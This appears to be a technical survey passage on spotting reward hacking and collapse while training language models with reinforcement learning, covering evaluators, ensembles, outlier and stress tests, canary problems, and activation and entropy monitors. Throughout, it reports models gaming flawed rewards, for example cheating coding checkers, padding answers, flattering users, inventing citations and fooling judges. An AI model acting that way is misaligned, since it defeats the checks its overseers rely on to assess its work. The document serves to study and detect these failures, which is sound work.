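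In a test for heavy tails, two open reward models scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. The test also included a search for high-scoring token sequences. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13.35.

With light-tailed errors unrelated to quality, they prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Real errors are often related to quality, as when a reward model favors length. Heavy tails also can't explain failures under bounded rewards, such as pass-or-fail tests and majority votes. None of the declines described so far has been traced to heavy tails.

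### Could the measurement create the jump?

A sharp drop on a graph may come from the way researchers score the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raised this objection to claims that language models suddenly gain abilities as they grow. If an answer counts only when all $L$ tokens are right, and each token is right with probability $p$ independently of the others, then

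$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

The same formula can make a decline look sudden. Suppose $p$ falls steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps, so the middle 80% of its decline takes 800 steps. The middle 80% of the decline in accuracy takes about 500 steps for 20-token answers but only about 55 for 200-token answers, even though $p$ falls at the same rate in both cases.

A pass mark can make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises smoothly with model size while a pass-or-fail measure jumps from 0 to 1 when the score reaches the pass mark.

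Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two measures. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the right option had the highest probability. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, so some apparent jumps came from tests too small to detect low accuracy.

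Changing the measure doesn't remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained from different random seeds can fall into two separate groups, one that has an ability and one that lacks it. This debate is about gains between models, but the same check applies to declines.

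A pass mark in the metric doesn't explain the sharp drops in the control tasks. Pan and colleagues measured true reward with quantities such as commute time, which have no pass mark, and the policies' behavior visibly changed. A pass mark also doesn't explain the collapse in Hong and colleagues' HPS run, because most of the metrics they tracked are continuous scores.

In the coding experiments, each rollout either cheats or doesn't, so measuring the share of cheating rollouts doesn't impose an artificial threshold. On a log-odds scale, the rise in cheating would look more gradual, and under natural policy gradient it would be a straight line. But if cheating solutions are worthless, the average true reward falls in proportion to their share, so the share is the better scale for judging the damage. A single onset date does impose an artificial threshold, because under Deng and colleagues'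 definition, a rise from 49% to 51% counts as onset even if it took many steps.

The objection partly applies to models rewarded for agreeing with themselves. Grading only final answers overstated the damage to Rahman and colleagues' model, which could still reason correctly. But the objection can't explain the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' run, where the text itself became nearly random.

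## Which measurements reveal a slow decline early?

A slow decline leaves plenty of time to react, but very little changes from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose a judge's scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points, and quality falls by 0.05 points per checkpoint. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs this many outputs from each of the two models compared:

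$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a slow decline between neighboring checkpoints takes about 25,000 outputs from each. By checkpoint 20, the model has lost a full point relative to the starting model, and detecting that loss takes about 63 outputs from each. Developers should therefore compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the starting model, instead of with the previous checkpoint.

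Comparing checkpoints only with the starting model can hide a decline. If quality rises by one point and then falls by one, the comparison shows a gain until the fall is complete. The best checkpoint so far can serve as a second reference, but picking it from noisy scores makes it look better than it is. With 63 outputs per checkpoint, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would score almost half a point too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh outputs removes this bias.

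Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if quality never changes, testing for a decline at each of 20 checkpoints can give at least one false alarm in up to 40% of runs, so it is worth repeating the test on fresh outputs before acting on an alarm.

### Why the training score keeps rising

Training makes high-reward outputs more likely, so the reward tends to rise whether or not quality does. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the two curves developers usually watch, reward and KL divergence, don't show a decline in quality. Only a separate evaluation reveals it, and production teams often skip that evaluation or run it only on the final checkpoint.

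*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that the training score can hide a decline. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions, with a weak or a strong judge. In all four runs, the training score peaked within 25 steps of the final checkpoint. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench.

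A training curve that levels off isn't a reliable warning. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping training jobs on a shared computing platform. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off caught only 38.3% of those with reward hacking and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule based on outside evaluations stopped 1.5% of healthy runs.

### A second evaluator kept out of training

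The most direct way to detect a decline is to score outputs with an evaluator that is not used in training. In the rubric experiments, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test questions every 25 steps. The researchers calculated the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training judge since the previous check that all three graders rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The trend is more informative than the level, because the share was already 39% at the first check, when the medical model was still improving.

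A second evaluator can miss a decline if it relies on the same flawed standard. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three graders preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% without it. The rubric gave little weight to errors and padding.

Optimization can also produce outputs that fool both evaluators. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed checkers, describes a policy whose outputs fooled the "gold" judge as well, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Evaluators that measure different things are therefore more useful than several similar ones. In the image experiments, the aesthetic score fell while the object-detector reward rose.

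The rubric experiments also tested a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the model wrote ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculated the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, that the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } (\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}})$$

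$\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if the rubric were in the prompt. Its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A warning based on $\Delta$ could still come four checks late, and each setting was run only once. $\Delta$ also can't detect problems that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept improving until the end, although the graders preferred the starting model when they judged without the rubric.

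### Losses that averages hide

An average can hold steady or rise while some answers get worse. If 50 prompts gain 0.2 points and 14 lose 0.5, the average over all 64 rises slightly. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, therefore tracked individual prompts while training small language models, about the size of GPT-2. The models answered the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints, and a Claude model rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. A prompt counted as hacked between two checkpoints if the learned reward rose and Claude's rating fell.

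For one prompt about tax software, the earlier answer named TurboTax and H&R Block, while the later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax." The reward rose, but the rating fell from 6 to 2.

In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no hacking between any two checkpoints, although some individual prompts were hacked. The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 50%, and in one of the three settings only 1 of 128 prompt comparisons counted as hacked.

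Noise could also account for most of the hacked prompts. Across all settings, the reward and the rating both changed in 448 prompt comparisons, and 127 of these counted as hacking. About 115 would have counted if the two had moved independently, with the same numbers of rises and falls.

The study compared neighboring checkpoints using one answer per prompt and one rating per judge, which makes small changes very hard to detect. The average ratings from Claude and a second judge, GPT-4o mini, moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint comparisons, close to the half expected from random fluctuations. In only one of those 14 did both averages move by more than 0.1 points. Following individual prompts is still worthwhile, but it requires several answers per prompt and a fixed reference. Grouping prompts by topic would require fewer answers and could still reveal a loss confined to one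 kind of question.

Abahana also trained a model to predict which prompts would be hacked next. The model used only information from before each change, including the reward, both ratings, answer length, repetition and KL divergence. Its AUROC was 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. But only 6.6% of the test cases were hacked, and the model's average precision, which summarizes how many alarms are correct across thresholds, was 0.26. At the reported threshold, it caught about 30 of 38 hacked cases and raised about 150 false alarms.

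Even these results may be too optimistic, because the training and test data shared prompts and training runs. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high previous rating from Claude, and a low previous reward also raised the predicted risk. Both patterns could come from regression to the mean, since unusually high ratings tend to fall at the next measurement and unusually low rewards tend to rise.

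### Disagreement among reward models

Some developers train several reward models and use their average score as the reward. When the models disagree about an output, at least some of them must be wrong, so disagreement might warn that the policy has reached outputs the models can't judge reliably. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measures it as the standard deviation of the $K$ models' scores:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

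*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) shaped later work on these ensembles. Both found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026). Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training. But *Helping or Herding?* also found errors that all the members shared, which averaging doesn't remove.

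Disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If four reward models all give padded answers 3 extra points, they agree perfectly, and their scores are the same as if padding really made answers 3 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation based only on the models' scores can distinguish these two cases. Telling them apart requires comparing the scores with outside evidence of quality.

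Their formulas also show that high disagreement can be a false alarm. The table applies them to four reward models, each with an error variance of 4.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Average squared disagreement | Error variance of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

The models disagree most when their average score is most accurate, because independent errors cancel out in the average. When their errors are nearly identical, the models agree, but their average is much less reliable.

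An ensemble of $J$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ is only as accurate as this many independent models:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

In Afrin and Shihab's measurements, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The four models may actually be worth somewhat more than 1.5, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four.

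A separate test on 120 math problems used reward models to choose the best of 32 answers. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and made the scores overstate quality less. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

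### KL divergence, length and diversity

KL divergence, answer length and diversity take little compute to measure at every checkpoint, but none of them measures quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that KL divergence can stay small even when a model learns a bad habit. Suppose the starting model opens 5% of its answers with flattery and the trained model opens all of them that way. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats for a whole answer, which is an average of 0.01 per token in a 300-token answer.

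*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating a KL divergence above 15 as a sign that the model has moved too far from its starting point. A model would reach that level by learning about five independent habits like the flattery, or five useful ones. KL divergence is more useful when developers know from earlier runs with the same reward model roughly where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues found almost the same peak for two sizes of language model, so a limit from one run may sometimes apply to another.

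Steadily growing answer length can be a sign of padding, but a model may also write longer answers because it reasons more carefully. Measuring length also won't detect a false claim that replaces a true one of the same length. In Abahana's study, the correlation between answer length and hacking was only 0.08, and answers generally got shorter during training.

A common measure of diversity is the share of three-word sequences in an answer that are distinct. The text "great question great question great question" has four such sequences, but only two are distinct, so it scores 50%. The measure detects repetition within one answer, but not a model that gives the same well-written answer to every prompt. Longer answers also tend to repeat more phrases, so the measure can fall without any loss of quality. So can token-level entropy, which falls when a model becomes correctly certain of an answer.

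The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends two further checks. One is to read the 20 highest-scoring answers for a shared pattern, which can uncover an exploit that nobody thought to measure. The other is to compare the current model with the starting model on prompts kept out of training, which measures quality directly against a fixed reference.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers before it calculates a score. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to discard information in those numbers that doesn't help predict human preferences. They found that answers damaged by overoptimization often ended up far from the starting model's answers in the resulting space. Their Cluster Separation Index (CSI) measures this in three steps:

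1. Group the trained model's answers into clusters and find the center of each.
2. Measure the distance from each center to the nearest answer by the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, then add up the results.

Suppose 95 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest starting answer, and 5 form a second cluster at a distance of 10. The index is then (95 × 0.1) + (5 × 10), or 59.5. If each cluster contains 50 answers, the index rises to 505. Because the index also grows with the total number of answers, every checkpoint needs the same sample size.

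When Miao and colleagues trained a chatbot with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, as outliers appeared, and stayed high. They describe this as timely detection, but they don't show that the jump came before quality fell, and they acknowledge that the method has some delay.

The method requires training a special kind of reward model, because outliers in an ordinary one were only weakly related to overoptimization. The method can still monitor a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

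The index is probably better at detecting a new kind of bad answer than a slow loss of quality. If every answer becomes slightly more padded but still resembles something the starting model wrote, the distances stay small.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the share of answers that are statistical outliers. They measure how far an answer $s$ lies from the starting model's average answer $\mu$, taking into account how much the starting answers vary in each direction:

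$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the starting answers. An answer is an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting answers, assuming they follow a bell curve. Even an unchanged model would therefore have about 10 outliers in 1,000 answers.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 labeled as hacked were much farther away than normal ones. The labels covered known patterns of reward hacking, so the experiments provide little evidence about hacks that GPT-4 would miss.

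Counting outliers also discards much of the evidence of a slow shift. In one dimension, if all the answers move by half a standard deviation, the share of outliers rises only from 1% to 2%. Detecting that rise takes about 2,300 answers from each model, while detecting the shift in the average position takes about 63.

### Does the score depend on content or format?

If an answer's score drops when only its formatting changes, the judge was probably rewarding the formatting. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into the Evaluator Stress Test. They make five versions of an answer with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make another five that keep the formatting but paraphrase the text or reduce it to its key points. They then calculate

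$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the original score minus the average score of the altered versions, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer when $G$ exceeds about 0.6.

In one example from Akter and colleagues, a clear summary lost 0.08 points when they changed its format and 0.15 when they changed its content, so $G$ was 0.35. A repetitive summary full of bullet points lost 0.31 when they changed its format but gained 0.12 when they changed its content, so its $G$ was 1.6, well above the threshold. Akter and colleagues say $G$ always lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when changing the content raises the score.

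Using paraphrases as the content changes could cause false alarms. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a fair judge should score it about the same. The score change due to content is then close to zero, and even a small effect of formatting can make $G$ large. Akter and colleagues automatically checked that the reformatted versions kept their meaning. When a version failed those checks, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

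The full system combines this test with two other detectors. One tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 human-labeled cases from four tasks: summarization, following instructions, safety, and long answers with citations. They report that, overall, 74.2% of the system's alarms were correct (precision) and that it caught 78.6% of the hacked cases (recall).

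Those overall figures are the same as the results for summarization judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Across all eight, precision averages about 72% and recall about 76%, close to the 71.7% and 75.2% reported for the full system in another test.

They also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 labeled episodes from 15 control environments. These figures provide little support for the stress test, because *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same results for six detectors. None of the six alters formatting or physics to see whether the score changes, and two use the true reward, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator.

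On language tasks, the stress test works best when the exploit depends on formatting. Used alone, it caught 76.4% of those cases but only 14.2% of confident false claims, 11.7% of cases of excessive agreement with the user and 18.3% of invented citations. Tracking agreement with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of these other exploits, which don't depend on formatting.

Akter and colleagues compare the full system with simpler signals using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Flagging every answer would score about 0.29. Length alone scored 0.53, a method based on KL divergence 0.65, ensemble disagreement 0.69 and the full system 0.73. Elsewhere, they report the same values for length and the full system as AUROC scores, so at least one label is probably wrong. An AUROC of 0.53 would mean that length was barely better than guessing.

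The system typically raised an alarm three checkpoints before human raters preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time. Quality may already have fallen a long way from its peak by then, so this doesn't show that the alarm came before the decline began. Some of the timing is also hard to reconcile with the described procedure. It uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, but the reported alarms in the summarization runs came at checkpoints 3 and 4.

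## Which measurements give warning of a sudden failure?

A sudden failure may take only a few dozen training steps, so a useful warning has to come from something that changes before quality does. Researchers have proposed watching for a handful of cheating rollouts, a pattern in the model's activations, unusually long episodes, or larger random swings in the model's behavior, but few have measured how many training steps before the failure these signs appear.

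### Catching an exploit while it is rare

Before an exploit takes over, it may already appear in a few rollouts. If a share $h$ of rollouts contains it, a developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once has to check this many:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)} \approx \frac{3}{h}$$

That is about 3,000 rollouts for an exploit that appears in 0.1% of them, and about 300 for one that appears in 1%.

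The time left after the exploit is first seen depends on how fast it spreads. The table assumes that the exploit's log-odds rise by the same amount at every training step.

| Rise in log-odds per step | Steps from 0.1% to 50% of rollouts | Steps from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 345 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 9 |

Checking ten times as many rollouts detects the exploit at 0.1% instead of 1%, but this gives only 23 more steps of warning at the middle growth rate and 5 at the fastest. The interval between checks matters at least as much. At the middle rate, an exploit just below 0.1% at one check makes up 13% of rollouts 50 steps later and reaches half after another 19 steps, while at the fastest rate it has already taken over within those 50 steps.

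Labeling every training rollout avoids the gaps between checks. With 256 rollouts per step and the middle growth rate, the exploit would probably show up by the time it reached about 0.1% of rollouts. Real exploits may leave more warning time than the table suggests, because under GRPO they grow more slowly while very rare.

In *Steering RL Training*, a sample of about 3,300 answers from the starting model would probably have contained an attempt to cheat, 80 to 100 steps before cheating overtook correct answers. Finding one early isn't enough to predict the onset of cheating, though, because Deng and colleagues found that the starting rate alone doesn't determine it.

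*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to estimate risks that are too rare to sample. The method measures how likely each test query is to elicit a behavior, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the far larger number of queries expected after release. This works for a finished model, but the probabilities keep changing during training, so the extrapolation can't show when an exploit will become dominant.

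### Planting easy exploits

Developers can make cheating easier to detect by testing the model on problems with an obvious flaw, which EleutherAI calls canaries. If the model cheats on 5% of canaries but only 0.1% of ordinary problems, checking 59 canary answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. The canaries have to stay out of training because training on them would reinforce the cheating.

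A planted flaw also makes cheating easier to recognize. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds exploits to text-based games in a way that lets a program reliably detect their use. EleutherAI's coding problems come with a flawed checker and a secure one, so a growing gap between the two checkers' scores suggests cheating. But in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, much of the gap came from the flawed checker accepting genuine attempts that had bugs.

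Canaries can warn of other exploits only if a model that learns one exploit also tends to use others, and this varies between models. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 types of exploit, then tested them on 13 new types without asking them to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B exploited the new flaws in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. A model like Qwen3-32B could learn one exploit in training and still answer the canaries honestly. EleutherAI lists canaries among the monitors it wants to test, so it is still unknown how much warning they give.

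### Estimating rare exploits from suggestive openings

In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate exploit rates that are too low to measure directly. Its method assumes that a model usually reasons about an exploit before using it, and it has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on cheating solutions with no reasoning attached.
2. Have the donor write reasoning for each coding problem, which often leans toward cheating.
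3. Give the first few words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish the answer.
4. Count the exploits, giving each a weight that corrects for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way.

With $m$ attempts, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model writes opening $y_i$, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the donor does.

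Suppose the donor uses a certain opening in 1 of 10 answers and the original model uses it in 1 of 100,000. Each exploit that follows this opening gets a weight of 0.0001. If half of the answers with this opening end in an exploit, the method estimates a rate of 5 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 600,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing an exploit.

EleutherAI tested the method while fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on other types of exploit. They chose fine-tuning over reinforcement learning because the experiments were cheaper and the results more predictable.

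| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. The last estimate is an impossible value. By checkpoint 15, fewer than 700 ordinary samples would have been enough to reveal an exploit.

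The early estimates were low because the donor's openings lead toward deliberate cheating, while most early exploits seemed accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass," compared with only 16.7% by checkpoint 44.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which types of exploit would later appear in more than 10% of answers, with an AUROC of 0.90 from the first two checkpoints and 1.00 from the first three. When Claude wrote the openings, without a donor, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.27 and 0.52.

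But this was an easy test. Of the 16 cases, 6 passed the 10% mark, and 8 of the 10 that didn't came from control models trained on unrelated material. A method that could only tell whether a model had trained on exploits, and otherwise guessed at random, would have an AUROC of 0.90. The donor also trained on examples of the exploits it was supposed to predict. The method may rank known exploits well, but nobody has shown that it works in a reinforcement learning run where cheating emerges by itself.

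### A monitor built before the cheating starts

A detector for cheating is hard to build before the model has cheated. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, got around this by having another language model write examples. Some examples used an exploit, some considered one but solved the problem honestly, and others never mentioned one. They ran this text through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated at that point, and recorded its activations.

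Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method, Representational Effective Theory (RET), compresses the activations up to each token into a short list of numbers, called a macrostate. RET learns macrostates that let a second network predict the next macrostate. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained one of the numbers to indicate cheating. They then applied this monitor, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to cheat over 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

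The monitor separated cheating tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. Across 553 responses, it flagged every one labeled as cheating and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning related to an exploit, including one that settled on an exploit but ended before the model wrote any code. The token-level test left out passages that merely considered cheating, which are probably the hardest to classify.

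A version of RET trained without cheating labels also gave an early signal within a response. On average, the macrostates moved toward patterns associated with cheating before the first token that a judge had marked as cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested responses from the end of the 360 steps, when the model had already learned to cheat, so their results don't show when during training the alarms would have begun.

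False alarms would matter more at that stage. The monitor raised 14 in 553 responses, a rate of at least 2.5%. At that rate, if the model cheated in 0.1% of 3,000 responses, the monitor would catch about 3 of them but also flag about 76 others. The false-alarm rate might be lower in a model that rarely thinks about exploits, but the developer would still have to read the flagged responses or compare the number of alarms with the starting model's. The monitor was also trained on three known types of exploit, so it is uncertain whether it would detect an unfamiliar one.

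### Behavior that changes before the reward

Some warning signs can be measured without access to activations. In a series of Verma's agent runs, the number of turns per episode rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. As a rule of thumb, Verma suggests setting an alarm at roughly 1.5 times the usual number of turns. Recording the count adds almost no overhead, but someone who checks it only every 20 steps could miss the warning.

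*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) measured the lead time of a more elaborate rule. Its agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and small bonuses for correctly predicting what it would observe next. The bonuses could change an episode's total by at most 0.1.

Every run that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed. When all attempts in a group fail, only small terms such as the bonus differ between them, and GRPO scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help. One collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent, and mostly repeated the same action. Its observations became easy to predict, but it completed no tasks. Because a completed task was worth at least 100 times as much as the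 bonus, the total reward fell too, so this was training instability rather than reward hacking.

Wang's alarm goes off when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95% and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set these thresholds using four collapsed runs, then tested the rule once on 14 others. Three of the 14 collapsed, and the alarm went off in all of them, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate dropped permanently to near zero. It also went off in one of the 11 runs that didn't collapse.

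This is better evidence of advance warning than most monitors have, but it comes from only three collapses. Even a rule that catches only 29% of collapses would have a 2.5% chance of catching all three. Wang never scored the rule on five later collapses. The rule also can't detect another kind of collapse, in which episodes don't reach the maximum length, that Wang saw in a larger model.

### A sharp rise in entropy

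Just before some collapses, entropy rises instead of falling. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, trained two 4-billion-parameter models on math and question-answering tasks. They say a run collapses at step $t$ if two conditions hold:

- within the next 50 steps, the reward falls below half of its value at step $t$
- it then stays below that level for at least 10 steps in a row

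By this definition, the four main runs collapsed at around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600. In each run, entropy rose sharply as the collapse began.

The definition can identify the start of a collapse only in hindsight, but that start comes before much of the damage. A run whose collapse starts at step 160 may keep more than half of its reward until step 210. An alarm on rising entropy could therefore leave some time to react, though YSS and colleagues didn't measure how much. Training used each batch of rollouts for four updates, so those 50 steps cover only about 12 batches.

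They also estimate how each token changes entropy. Let $p_s$ be the probability of the token the model chose, $A$ its advantage, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\rho$ the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. For a single update,

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\rho A\left[p_s \ln p_s - \sum_j p_j^2 \ln p_j + H\left(p_s - \sum_j p_j^2\right)\right]$$

where the sums run over all possible next tokens and $H$ is the current entropy. Suppose there are only two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With $\rho = 1$ and an advantage of 1 or −1, the entropy changes by these multiples of the learning rate:

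| Chosen token | If training rewards it | If training penalizes it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (90%) | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Unlikely (10%) | +0.36 | −0.36 |

Rewarding an unlikely token or penalizing a likely one spreads out the token probabilities. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) confirmed this pattern in training runs, although it found rare exceptions in theory.

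YSS and colleagues have some evidence that the rise in entropy helps cause the collapse. When they discarded the updates predicted to raise entropy most, all four runs stayed stable. When they also discarded those predicted to lower it most, the runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. But they chose settings that made collapse likely, including a very loose limit on how far each update could raise a token's probability. Their rewards came from checking answers and fell during the collapse, so the runs don't show whether entropy would rise before a model starts exploiting a flawed reward.

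*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports agent experiments in which entropy surged late in training, after the reward had leveled off. For one small Llama model in a shopping simulator, the reward dropped abruptly after the surge. In other runs, the reward only stopped improving, so a surge isn't always followed by a collapse.

Some other signals of instability appear too late to give warning. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) tracked how closely gradients aligned with one another during training. Near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, the alignment looked normal until it jumped around the time of the collapse. Earlier runs were a better basis for predicting collapse. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the product of the collapse step and the learning rate was the same at three learning rates, so halving the rate doubled the number of steps before collapse.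 The rule failed at lower rates, where runs lasted longer than predicted.

Control tasks offer a more encouraging example. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) trained simulated robots with an algorithm that estimates future reward, and these estimates sometimes grew out of control. In 24 such runs, each planned to last 80,000 steps, the estimates left their normal range a median of about 6,300 steps before an automatic safeguard flagged the run. The share of inactive units in the network, another common warning sign, predicted the failures no better than chance.

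### Reading entropy in both directions

Falling entropy can be a warning that a model's outputs are losing variety. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions for different lengths of time, then trained each version with GRPO. They proposed flagging runs whose entropy falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150.

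| Passes through the worked solutions | Fall in entropy | Alarm | Best share of problems solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24% | No | 81% |
| 1.9 | 44% | No | 75% |
| 2.9 | 56% | Yes | 67% |
| 3.8 | 28% | No | 61% |
| 5.8 | 64% | Yes | 48% |

The alarm flagged the worst version but did not flag the second worst, even though it flagged another version that did better. Aphale and Liu also chose the threshold using these same runs. For the worst version, the alarm came late, at step 150. In one run, the share of problems solved within ten tries peaked at 53% at step 50 and had fallen to 18% by step 200, so much of the loss may have happened before the alarm.

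A more direct measure is the share of rollout groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, since GRPO learns nothing from those groups. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $g$ rollouts is uniform with probability

$$P(\text{same reward}) = p^g + (1-p)^g$$

With groups of eight attempts, more than half the groups are uniform (all successes or all failures) once the success rate $p$ falls below 8.3%. At 2%, the lowest average success rate in Aphale and Liu's runs, 85% of groups are uniform. In two of Wang's runs, the share of groups in which every attempt failed began rising before the success rate reached zero.

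Low entropy can also be a sign of success. In one of Wang's healthy runs, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. In collapsed runs, entropy recovered to between 0.39 and 0.52 while the agents still completed no tasks, so someone who saw only the final readings might mistake those agents for healthy ones.

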